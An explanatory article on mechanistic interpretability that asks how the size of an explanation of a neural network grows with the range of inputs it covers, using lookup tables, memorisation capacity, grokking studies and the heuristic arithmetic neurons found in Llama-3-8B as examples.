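# How the Size of a Neural Network's Explanation Grows with the Range of Inputs It Covers

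## Measuring an explanation against the number of inputs it covers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, and no programmer writes the procedure the network follows. To learn that procedure, researchers have to find the parts of the network that matter for a task and work out what they do.

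An explanation of a network covers a particular set of inputs, often a small one. Suppose researchers have explained how a network adds whole numbers up to 100 and want to extend the explanation to numbers up to 1,000. If the network has memorised the sums, the explanation becomes about a hundred times longer, because there are about a hundred times as many pairs of numbers to add. If it uses column addition, the method children learn at school, the explanation hardly changes. How fast an explanation grows as it covers more inputs is therefore some evidence about the kind of procedure the network uses.

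Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether language models do arithmetic by a robust algorithm or by memorising, and concluded that they do neither. They found heuristic neurons, each of which fires on a simple pattern in the input and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it. It is hard to tell from a few of these neurons whether the whole collection is closer to a list of memorised answers or to a general method. One way to find out is to count how many more neurons are needed to cover a wider range of numbers.

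### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. The neuron "fires" when its activation is high. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, most neurons sit in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at one position in the text. Attention heads, the other main component, move information between positions.

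*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a neuron that is easy to explain. It is active on the word "blue", close to zero otherwise, and able to shift the output towards or away from blue things when an experimenter changes its activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often work with features instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. In practice this is often a direction, a fixed mixture of many neurons' activations. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and the nodes of a circuit among the objects called features, so a count of "features" is of little use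 unless its author states which objects it includes.

Fourier features matter a good deal for arithmetic. A Fourier feature represents a number n as an angle on a circle, using the pair cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), where T is the period after which the angle repeats. With period 10, each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72, and 72 degrees is the angle for 2, the last digit of 12. Because 2 and 12 share an angle at this period, a feature with another period, such as 100, has to separate them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) groups 28 addition neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B by such periods.

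A circuit is a set of components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Researchers commonly find circuits by activation patching. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, ran a model on "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activity with its activity on "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They included the components with a large effect in the circuit.

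Researchers check a circuit with ablation. They switch off part of the network, or replace its activity with something uninformative, to see what depends on that part. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes zero ablation, which sets the activity to zero; mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over some set of inputs; and resample ablation, which replaces it with the activity from a different input. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies from input to input.

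Faithfulness is the share of the full network's performance that remains when only the explained parts are working. A common formula subtracts a baseline:

F(C) = (P(C) − P(∅)) / (P(M) − P(∅))

Here P is a score on the task, M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the whole model scores 1.0, the circuit 0.98 and the fully ablated model 0.6, faithfulness is (0.98 − 0.6)/(1.0 − 0.6), or 0.95. Nikankin and colleagues defined P as the raw score of the correct answer divided by the highest raw score of any answer. Their arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations.

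The reverse test removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call the result completeness. A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, because removing it leaves nothing useful. But Barez and colleagues use the same word for how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for, so a high value is good under their definition.

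### The growth exponent

The domain is the set of inputs that an explanation should cover, and N is the number of inputs in it. S is the size of the explanation, measured in neurons, features, rules, bits or proof steps. If S = cN^b for some constant c, then b is the growth exponent. Taking logarithms gives log S = log c + b log N, so b is the slope of the line on a plot of log S against log N.

Measured sizes need not fall on a straight line. The local exponent is the slope between two particular domain sizes:

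b = (log S₂ − log S₁) / (log N₂ − log N₁)

If an explanation becomes ten times larger when its domain becomes a hundred times larger, its local exponent is 1/2. The constant c does not affect the exponent, so making an explanation larger than necessary by the same factor on every domain leaves the exponent unchanged.

A lookup table, which stores one answer for each input, has an exponent of exactly 1. A general algorithm is a single procedure that uses the same parts for many inputs, so it covers a larger domain with few or no new parts.

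### Four ways to add two numbers

When the two numbers being added (the operands) are each integers from 0 to R − 1, there are N = R² possible inputs. Four schemes give the correct sum for all of them.

A full table stores the answer to every pair of operands. The per-operand scheme stores one entry, such as a length or an angle, for each value that each operand can take, and a fixed step combines the two entries and reads off the result. Storing a separate entry for each value is fairly realistic, because Llama-3-8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol with its own stored numbers. The digit scheme uses a small table for column addition. Each entry gives the result digit and new carry for one combination of a digit from each operand and a carry of 0 or 1 from the column to the right, so the table has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. One version has a separate copy of this table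 for each digit position, and the other uses a single copy in a loop that runs until no digits remain.

| Size in table entries | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | Local exponent, R = 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| One entry per operand value | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Digit table, one copy per position | 200 | 400 | 600 | 0.12 |
| Digit table in a loop | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

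The number of inputs N equals the size of the full table. The exponents are for size plotted against N, and plotting against R instead would double them. The listed sizes exclude fixed machinery, such as the loop instruction, and the labels for the possible answers. Adding an entry for each of the 2R − 1 answers would nearly double the size of the per-operand scheme, to 39, 399 and 3,999 entries, but its exponent would stay at about 0.50.

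The written-out digit table grows logarithmically, with size 100 × log₁₀ N at these values of R, so no single power of N describes it. Its local exponent is 0.15 between R = 10 and R = 100 and 0.09 between R = 100 and R = 1,000. Over the whole range, the size triples while the domain grows ten-thousandfold, which gives an exponent of 0.12. For any S proportional to log N, the local exponent at a given N is 1/ln N, which falls from 0.22 at a hundred inputs to 0.07 at a million and approaches zero without reaching it. Polylogarithmic growth, meaning growth like a power of log N, is also eventually slower than any positive power of N.

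A single count on a small domain cannot distinguish these schemes. At R = 10, both digit schemes need 200 entries and the full table needs 100, so the most general method looks the least compact. This is because single-digit sums never involve an incoming carry, which leaves half of the digit table unused. At R = 100, the per-operand scheme and the looped digit table tie at 200. Nikankin and colleagues used operands from 0 to 300, which gives 301 values and 90,601 possible additions. At that range, the per-operand scheme needs 602 entries and the written-out digit table needs 600, although the first grows like the square root of N and the second like its logarithm.

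Even two counts can mislead if both domains are small, because real explanations include some parts that are needed however many inputs they cover. Suppose a network memorises every sum but also uses 3,000 parts to read the question and format the answer. Its explanation has 3,100 parts at R = 10 and 13,000 at R = 100, a local exponent of 0.31. The exponent reveals the lookup table only between R = 100 and R = 1,000, where it rises to 0.94. A low exponent over small domains may therefore reflect only the fixed parts.

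### One network on wider inputs, or a new network for each range

Two different experiments can produce a curve of S against N. In a fixed-network experiment, researchers take one trained network and explain its behaviour on wider and wider sets of inputs. In a new-network experiment, they train a separate network for each range of inputs and explain each network on its own range. The exponents from the two experiments have different meanings, even though the plots look alike.

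Because the network is fixed, an explanation can grow only by including more of the network's existing parts. An explanation that is right for every pair below 1,000 is also right for every pair below 100, so the smallest perfect explanation can never shrink as the domain widens. It also cannot use more parts than the network has. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models with between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A full addition table for R = 1,000 has nearly three times as many entries as the largest of these models has neurons. A model that memorised sums would have to use the same neurons for several sums or get many of them wrong. In either case, the neuron count would level off even if the model had no general algorithm.

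A fixed network may also stop working outside the range of inputs it handles well. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports a circuit of 7 nodes and 4 edges that determines how the model closes a nested list in Python code. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the preceding text. On longer lists the average becomes diluted, and both the circuit and the full model give wrong completions. The same 7 nodes still account for the model's behavior, so S stays constant and the explanation remains good, even though the model no longer performs the task. This can happen because faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the network, not whether the network's output is correct. A flat curve for a fixed network therefore needs to be reported with the network's accuracy at every domain size.

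Combining circuits found on narrow slices of inputs can also make the explanation of a wide domain look larger than it needs to be. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia language models one simple copying task and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. They extracted 75 circuits from four frequency bands and a mixed control. The circuits differed from band to band, and in the largest model only 15.4 per cent of the connections found in any condition appeared in all five. Yet circuits from one band generally worked on the others, and in every model above the smallest, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. Much of the apparent variety was extraction noise, since two circuits from the same band in the largest model shared 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, compared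 with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands.

Explaining each band separately and adding up the parts would make the explanation grow with the domain, even though a single circuit would explain nearly all of the domain. It is safer to test the existing explanation on the wider domain first and add parts only where it fails.

In a new-network experiment, the networks have no common ceiling and may not all use the same mechanism. Training might produce a full table with 100 entries at R = 10 and a looped digit table with 200 entries at R = 1,000. The local exponent would be 0.08, which describes neither mechanism. Such a curve measures how the outcome of training depends on the range, but it is also affected by everything else that differs between the networks, including their width, the length of training and the random starting weights. If the researchers use wider networks for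 wider ranges, the neuron count may rise only because the same computation is spread over more neurons.

### Equal faithfulness

Explanation sizes are comparable only at equal faithfulness, because researchers can make any explanation smaller by letting it explain less. For example, if someone keeps only the 10,000 entries for operands below 100 from the full table at R = 1,000, the table is right on 1 per cent of the domain. The local exponent between the complete 100-entry table at R = 10 and this partial table is 1/2, the same as for the per-operand scheme, although both are plain lookup tables.

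Published circuits seldom happen to perform equally well. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues needed 6 attention heads for an addition circuit with a faithfulness of 0.97 and 20 heads for a multiplication circuit with a faithfulness of 0.90. This ratio probably understates the difference, since the multiplication circuit is less faithful despite being larger. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a target loss of 0.15 on each task (loss is a penalty for poor predictions). They prune the network to the smallest circuit they can find that reaches the target, then count its connections. They repeat this for other targets, which gives a curve of size against performance. To study how explanations grow, a researcher would draw such a curve for each domain size and compare circuit sizes at the same performance. A target expressed as a share of the network's own performance suits this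 better than an absolute loss, because the network itself may do worse on the wider domain.

A change in the pruning threshold can distort a small exponent. Bayat Makou and colleagues pruned their circuits with a threshold that sets how much each removed connection may disturb the output. Moving it one step along their grid of eleven settings changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. Over a hundredfold increase in N, an unnoticed change of that size produces a spurious local exponent of 0.15 to 0.24. The written-out digit table has a true local exponent of 0.15 between R = 10 and R = 100, so an inconsistent threshold could hide logarithmic growth or make it appear where there is none.

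Comparing explanations at equal faithfulness also requires measuring faithfulness the same way each time. Miller and colleagues retested a well-known circuit that picks out the right name in sentences about two people in the language model GPT-2. The circuit originally scored 87 per cent, but it scored anywhere from below 0 to above 100 per cent under other reasonable choices, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, or replacing activations with values from another input instead of an average. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that measured accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher when the test keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component instead of only the connections in the circuit.

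The average used in mean ablation depends on the domain. When all operands are below 100, their hundreds digit is always zero, so the activity representing it is constant. Mean ablation preserves that activity, and the circuit can leave out the parts that handle the digit. When operands can be anything below 1,000, the digit varies and the circuit must include those parts. This growth is legitimate because the wider task requires more, but it means researchers should report which inputs they averaged over.

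An average score can also hide where an explanation fails. Miller and colleagues found that their circuit matched the model on average but differed greatly from it on many individual prompts. If operands are drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, only 1 per cent of pairs have both numbers below 100, so an explanation could be wrong on all of these pairs and still score 99 per cent. Scoring each part of the domain separately would reveal this.

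### The same unit throughout

The choice of unit can change a count by orders of magnitude. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuits were about 100 times smaller when they counted the activations of individual MLP neurons than when they counted the coordinates of the MLP's output, the vector in which the block has mixed its neurons. If a researcher counted output coordinates at R = 10 and neuron activations at R = 100, the change of unit would cancel the hundredfold growth of a full table.

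Using one unit consistently removes that error, but the exponent can still depend on the unit. Measuring in bits changes it only slightly. At R = 10 there are 19 possible sums, so each sum takes 5 bits. At R = 1,000 there are 1,999, so each takes 11. The full table grows from 500 bits to 11 million, which gives an exponent of 1.09 instead of 1.

The effect is far larger for the parts of a real network. Li and Subramani tested six tasks, including addition, and extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task by taking the 10 per cent of parts with the highest importance scores. They measured the share of each circuit made up of parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the median share was 88.6 per cent with one scoring method and 78.4 per cent with another. When the parts were single neurons, it was 3.9 and 4.5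 per cent. The explanation therefore grows with almost every added example when it is counted in neurons, but barely grows when it is counted in whole components.

Both figures should be discounted somewhat. The models have only 234 to 1,188 components, so a component count starts near its maximum and can't rise much. The neuron figure has the opposite problem, because a 10 per cent quota includes more than 20,000 neurons per example, many of which may contribute almost nothing. Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons, though on a much simpler grammatical task.

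## Networks that memorise: size in proportion to the answers stored

A lookup table has a growth exponent of 1 by definition. A network that has memorised its answers contains no visible list, so experiments are needed to find out whether its size grows the same way. Researchers usually test this by assigning each question a random answer. No rule then connects the answers, so a network that gets them all right must have stored them.

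### Why random answers force linear growth

A table of N questions, each with one of V equally likely answers, can be filled in V^N ways. A complete explanation has to identify which of these tables the network stores, and S bits can distinguish at most 2^S possibilities. Covering every possible table therefore takes at least log₂(V^N) = N log₂ V bits, which is proportional to N. A clever encoding can describe a few tables in fewer bits, but there are so few short bit strings that fewer than one table in a thousand can have a description at least 11 bits shorter than N log₂ V.

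Tolerating mistakes reduces the number of bits needed per answer, but the description still grows in proportion to the number of answers. With 113 possible answers, a perfect description takes 6.8 bits per answer, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time still takes about 5.7.

The argument applies to typical tables, which follow no simple rule. The table for addition modulo 113 does follow one, since each entry is the remainder when the sum of two numbers from 0 to 112 is divided by 113. The full table has 113² = 12,769 entries, but a short instruction and the number 113, which takes 7 bits to write, describe all of it. At a modulus of 1,009, the table is about 80 times as large, but the number takes only 10 bits. The shortest description of a structured table can grow as slowly as log N, though training may not find one that short.

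### How many bits a parameter holds

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much random data a language model can store in its weights, also called parameters. They generated strings of 64 symbols, choosing each symbol at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each symbol carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. They trained GPT-2-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on collections of different sizes. To find out how much a model had stored, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the model's predictions, where well-predicted symbols take fewer bits. They then subtracted this number from the total information in the strings.

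The stored information rose in step with the amount of data until the model was full, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained with 16-bit numbers averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and those trained with 32-bit numbers averaged 3.83, so doubling the precision added only 9 per cent. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 4.2. Morris and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds on capacity because training may not find the best solution.

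Capacity was nearly proportional to model size. Between the smallest and largest 32-bit models in the results, the parameter count rises 85-fold and the capacity 80-fold, a slope of 0.99 on logarithmic axes. The smallest network able to hold N random answers therefore grows in proportion to N, as a lookup table would. In a network of fixed size, the number of stored bits grows in proportion to the number of answers it is trained on (an exponent of 1) until the network is full, then stays constant (an exponent of 0).

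A table of random answers for all pairs of numbers modulo 113 has 12,769 entries of 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network would need about 24,000 parameters to store them. This is a rough estimate that no one has tested directly, and it extrapolates below the smallest model in the capacity results, which had about 80,000 parameters. For a modulus of 1,009, the same calculation gives 10.2 million bits and 2.8 million parameters. The local exponent between the two tables is 1.09, as it was for the full addition table measured in bits.

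The number of bits stored per parameter in this calculation is uncertain. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured capacity in small transformers using random answers from 115 symbols, the vocabulary for arithmetic modulo 113. They found about 0.785 bits per parameter, lower than the other study's figure by a factor of nearly five, which raises the estimate for the random table from 24,000 parameters to about 111,000. Their training included a strong penalty on large weights and randomly disabled some of the network's activity, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, capacity rose almost linearly with parameter count across the six network widths they tried, consistent with the scaling in the other study.

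A network needs to be even larger to store nearly every answer correctly. In a separate set of runs, Song and Ye measured how long networks took to reach 99 per cent accuracy on random answers. No network reached that accuracy within the training limit when the data filled more than about 51 per cent of its estimated capacity.

### When memorising costs more than generalising

In an earlier study, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) approached the same question through the size of the weights. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then generalises after much more training. They trained one-layer transformers with weight decay, a penalty on the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can both fit the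 training data. The researchers call one circuit more efficient than another if it gives the correct answer the same raw score with a smaller norm.

Their theory starts from what happens when someone adds a training example. The generalising circuit already gets the new example right, so it does not have to change. The memorising circuit has to store it, which takes a larger norm. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits need the same norm. Weight decay favours the generalising circuit above that size and the memorising circuit below it.

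To test this on addition modulo 113, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. They trained others on large sets of correct answers to get generalising circuits, and checked that more than 95 per cent of the strength of the output scores came from the method of adding angles that networks learn for this task. When they compared norms at equal raw scores, the norm rose with dataset size in the memorising networks but stayed constant in the generalising ones. Results varied considerably with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising circuits were more efficient than some of the generalising ones.

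The theory also predicted two behaviours that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, no one had reported. The first was ungrokking: a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on a set below the critical size. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then on small subsets. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100 per cent to near zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. As the theory predicted, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because weight decay affects both circuits alike. They saw the same pattern in many other modular arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

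The second behaviour was semi-grokking, a late improvement to middling accuracy when the two circuits are evenly matched. It was much harder to produce. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least 6 clearly ended this way, including one that settled at 83 per cent accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

These experiments support the claim that memorising more data requires larger weights, but they don't give a single crossover point. Networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples when they started from a generalising solution, but needed about 2,000 when they started from random weights. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept. They also accept that their explanation is incomplete, because it relies on weight decay and grokking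 sometimes occurs without it.

The networks could have memorised far more than they did. Their layer sizes imply about 226,000 weights, enough to store the entire random table at either estimate of capacity. They stopped memorising because it had become less efficient than the alternative, well before they ran out of capacity. By contrast, when Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, performance on new text began to improve only once the data exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a full model has to share information between examples.

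Limited capacity can't fully explain why some networks learn without memorising, however. Song and Ye found small networks that learned modular division without memorising first, even when they had more than enough capacity to store the training answers. The smallest networks that solved the task almost perfectly had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to memorise the training half of the table, which is about 55,000 at modulus 113 by Song and Ye's formula. A network's capacity therefore limits how much it could have memorised, but gives little indication of whether it did.

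### Random answers and learnable rules in the same units

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, compare random and learnable answers directly. They encode each training answer using the model's prediction just before the model trains on it, and add up the code lengths. They then subtract the code length the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. The difference, called the excess description length, estimates how much the model has learned that carries over to new data.

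With random answers, the total grows linearly and the excess is zero on average, because earlier answers don't help with later ones. A network that memorises them and then guesses confidently on new questions could have a negative excess. For learnable answers, Donoway and colleagues analyse a toy task with a fixed number of concepts, each of which can be learned from one example. The table below applies their formulas to random yes-or-no answers and to 100 one-bit concepts, where further examples of a concept add no bits once the model has learned it.

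| Training examples | Random answers, total bits | Learnable concepts, total bits | Learnable concepts, excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

With ten examples, the two totals are almost the same because nearly every example introduces a new concept. The local exponent for the learnable concepts is 0.82 from 10 to 100 examples, 0.20 from 100 to 1,000, and practically zero after that. Someone who measured only the first interval could easily mistake the concepts for a lookup table with a little noise.

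The excess is a poor substitute for explanation size. Its local exponent over the first interval is 1.75, higher than a lookup table's, and for random answers it leaves out everything the network has stored. The total code length behaves more like explanation size. These results are theoretical and apply to simplified learners. For real language models, Donoway and colleagues only preview a companion paper's finding that the excess falls to nearly zero when experimenters shuffle the training labels at random.

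### From stored bits to explained parts

None of these measurements counts the parts of an explanation. Varma and colleagues say that they don't understand the algorithm behind memorisation, and they define the memorising circuit's output as whatever output doesn't come from the angle method. Without a description of how a network stores its answers, we have no list of neurons or rules to count.

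Parameter norm is the weaker proxy. If each stored answer had its own weights, all of similar size, the sum of the squared weights would be proportional to N. The norm is the square root of that sum, so it would grow with an exponent of 1/2, and a pure lookup table would appear to grow like the scheme with one entry per operand value. Real networks use the same weights for many answers, so even this conversion is only a rough guide.

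The number of stored bits is more firmly tied to explanation size, because the counting argument applies to any complete explanation. If describing one part takes at most B bits, an explanation of a random table needs at least N log₂ V / B parts. This minimum grows linearly with N only if B stays fixed. B may rise when researchers train wider networks for larger tables, because each neuron then has more connections and so more room for stored answers.

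In the transformers that Song and Ye trained, the number of neurons is proportional to the width, while the number of parameters grows roughly with the width squared. At their capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, memorising a random table would take about 440 neurons for modulus 113 and about 4,800 for modulus 1,009. The number of answers rises 80-fold but the number of neurons only 11-fold, which gives a local exponent of 0.55 for a network that only memorises. An exponent near 1/2 in neurons is therefore weak evidence against memorisation when the networks differ in width. This distortion does not occur within a single trained network, because its width is constant.

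## Heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B arithmetic

In October 2024, Nikankin and colleagues reported that about 3,200 neurons perform most of the late-stage computation for each of the four basic arithmetic operations in Llama-3-8B. These neurons all belong to one trained network, so differences in width cannot distort the count. To interpret the count, a researcher has to compare it with either the size of a full table of answers or a second count on a wider range of numbers.

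The researchers gave the model no extra training on arithmetic and no worked examples. It had to answer each question in a single step, without intermediate working.

### How the model answers 226 − 68

Language models process text in units called tokens. Llama-3-8B treats each number in "226 − 68 =" as one token, so the prompt has four tokens, and the answer, 158, is a fifth. The model predicts the answer from its activity at the equals sign, so information about both operands must reach that position first.

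Nikankin and colleagues found the components involved by activation patching, and scored the effect of each patch as

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the right answer (158), r′ is the answer to the prompt that supplied the patched-in activity (38, for "21 + 17 ="), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. If a patch raised the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowered the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, its score would be (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5. The researchers averaged the scores over 100 prompts per operation, all of which the model answers correctly.

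Three attention heads matter for all four operations. One copies the first operand to the equals sign, one copies the operator and one copies the second operand. Subtraction uses three more heads. The MLPs perform most of the remaining computation. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's activity after each layer. It was accurate only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. They concluded that the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer.

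Each of those 16 MLPs has 14,336 neurons, according to the developers' paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. In each layer, they kept the 200 neurons with the largest average effect and replaced the activity of the others with its average. The circuit remained highly faithful. The 200 neurons are about 1.4 per cent of a layer (the researchers round this to 1.5), and the total over 16 layers is 3,200.

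The 3,200 neurons are only part of an explanation. The count excludes the attention heads and the 229,376 neurons in the 16 earlier MLPs. Those earlier neurons contribute too. Some in the first MLP fire for numbers near 17 or 170, for numbers above 100, or for numbers ending in 8, and the later neurons can build on these features. The researchers found that about 1 per cent of the first MLP's neurons were enough, but they did not reduce the other early layers in the same way. The average faithfulness of 0.96 was measured on the circuit with all its MLP neurons intact, before the reduction to 200 per layer.

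### What the neurons respond to

Neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. When it fires, it slightly raises the scores of all numbers in that range, so other neurons have to separate 158 from 157 or 159. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers with a 5 in the tens place. The first two neurons both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 gets an increase from all three. The model adds up many such small increases, and the number with the highest total becomes its answer.

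The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues identified fall into five types:

- a number lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180
- a number leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5
- a number's digits match a pattern, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place
- the two operands are equal
- the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (for division only)

The range, remainder and digit heuristics can apply to either operand or to the answer. Neurons that respond to a single operand often provide information for later layers rather than promoting answers directly.

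The researchers labelled thousands of neurons with an automatic test. For each heuristic, they counted the questions that fit it and took the same number of questions from the top of the neuron's ranking. The neuron received the label if the two lists shared at least 60 per cent of their questions. With operands from 0 to 300, for example, 4,216 subtractions have an answer between 150 and 180, so at least 2,530 of a neuron's top 4,216 questions had to have an answer in that range. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one heuristic.

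The 60 per cent threshold is much stricter for some heuristics than for others. A neuron unrelated to the heuristic being tested would score about 9 per cent if the heuristic is that the answer lies between 150 and 180, since 9 per cent of the possible subtractions have such an answer, but about 50 per cent if it is that the first operand is even. Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to check against, so they chose the threshold by estimating false positives and false negatives by hand. They also acknowledge that people defined the heuristic types after looking at the neurons, so the labels may impose human categories on the model.

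The share of labelled neurons also depends heavily on the list of heuristics. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the 320 neurons with the largest effects on addition in the same model, but only for heuristics about single digits of the answer. Only 66 neurons, about 20 per cent, matched one. Yet a simple classifier could predict each digit of the answer from the activity of all 320 neurons with over 90 per cent accuracy. Many of the neurons therefore carry information about the answer without matching any heuristic on the shorter list.

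### Switching the heuristics off

Labels describe when a neuron fires, but they don't establish that the model uses it. Nikankin and colleagues tested this with two knockout experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers set the activity of all of a heuristic's neurons to zero, one heuristic at a time. For each heuristic, they compared accuracy on 100 questions that fit it with accuracy on 100 that did not. For example, "226 − 68" fits the heuristic "the first operand is even". On average, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on the questions that fit, from 95 per cent to 66, and by less on the others.

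The model still got most of the fitting questions right. The researchers say this is because some neurons miss many of the questions their label covers, and because the model uses several heuristics for every question, so the remaining ones can often make up for the loss.

The other experiment removed that backup. For each question, the researchers listed all the heuristics that fit its operands and answer, then silenced the best-matching neurons from those heuristics together. Accuracy fell much further than when they silenced the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model with public copies from different stages of training, silencing 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage tested. They found no sign that the model had used a different mechanism earlier in training, and on their project page Nikankin and colleagues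 call the existence of a separate, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely".

Both experiments are evidence that the model relies on these neurons and that the labels help predict which questions depend on them. They are weaker evidence that no algorithm is involved, because removing parts of an algorithm would also reduce accuracy on some questions more than others. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that heuristic neurons may be parts of circuits that each handle one digit of the answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the literature on language-model arithmetic as split between evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics.

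The number of neurons a researcher finds also depends on the test. When Du and colleagues silenced their 320 neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, while silencing 320 random neurons had no effect. Nikankin and colleagues kept ten times as many neurons. The two counts are compatible because breaking a computation can take far fewer neurons than running it.

### Why some answers are wrong

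Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B gets questions wrong because too few heuristics cover them, much as a lookup table usually gives a wrong answer because an entry is missing or faulty. They compared 50 questions that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the ones it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average.

The researchers then added up how much the heuristic neurons raised the right answer's score, accounting for how strongly each neuron fired. This total was slightly lower for questions the model got wrong. They concluded that the model fails mainly because its heuristics raise the right answer's score too little, rather than because it has too few of them.

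The evidence for this is fairly thin, since the samples are small and the difference is slight. The total also leaves out the neurons' effect on the scores of wrong answers. The model picks the number with the highest score, so it can fail because the neurons raise a wrong answer's score too much, even if they raise the right answer's score by a normal amount.

An experiment by Du and colleagues gives the conclusion some independent support. They collected 388 additions where the model got the last digit wrong. For each one, they silenced the top 50 neurons for the wrong digit and set the top 50 for the right digit to their typical activity on questions with that digit. This corrected 213 of the errors. The neurons needed for the right digit were evidently present in those cases, although the experimenters had to know the right answer to choose them.

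These results make it harder to count what an explanation covers, because several heuristics can apply to a question and still produce the wrong answer. With a table, it is enough to check whether the entry is there. Extending the model's range may therefore depend on making the neurons' effects on the answer stronger or better balanced, as well as on adding neurons.

### Neurons, weights and table entries

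Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as lying between an algorithm and memorisation. Comparing the 3,200 neurons for addition with a table of all the sums can make this more precise. The comparison below uses their counts, the published layer sizes and simple arithmetic, but it is not in their paper.

With operands from 0 to 300, there are 90,601 additions, or about 28 for each of the 3,200 neurons. If the operands and sum can be anything from 0 to 1,000, the limit the researchers give for single-token numbers, there are 501,501 ordered pairs, or about 157 per neuron. Counted this way, the heuristics are far more compact than a table. But the figure of 157 is generous, because the researchers analysed operands only up to 300, for efficiency, and did not show that the same neurons are enough for the larger domain.

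A neuron is also much bigger than a table entry. Each MLP neuron in Llama-3-8B has three lists of weights, two that determine when it fires and one that determines what it adds to the output. Each list has 4,096 weights, so one neuron has 12,288 weights, and 3,200 neurons have about 39 million. A sum from 0 to 600 takes 9.2 bits, so the smaller table takes about 0.84 million bits. The neurons have 47 weights for every bit in that table, and a weight normally takes more than one bit to write down. The larger table takes about 5 million bits, so the neurons still have about 8 weights for every bit in it.

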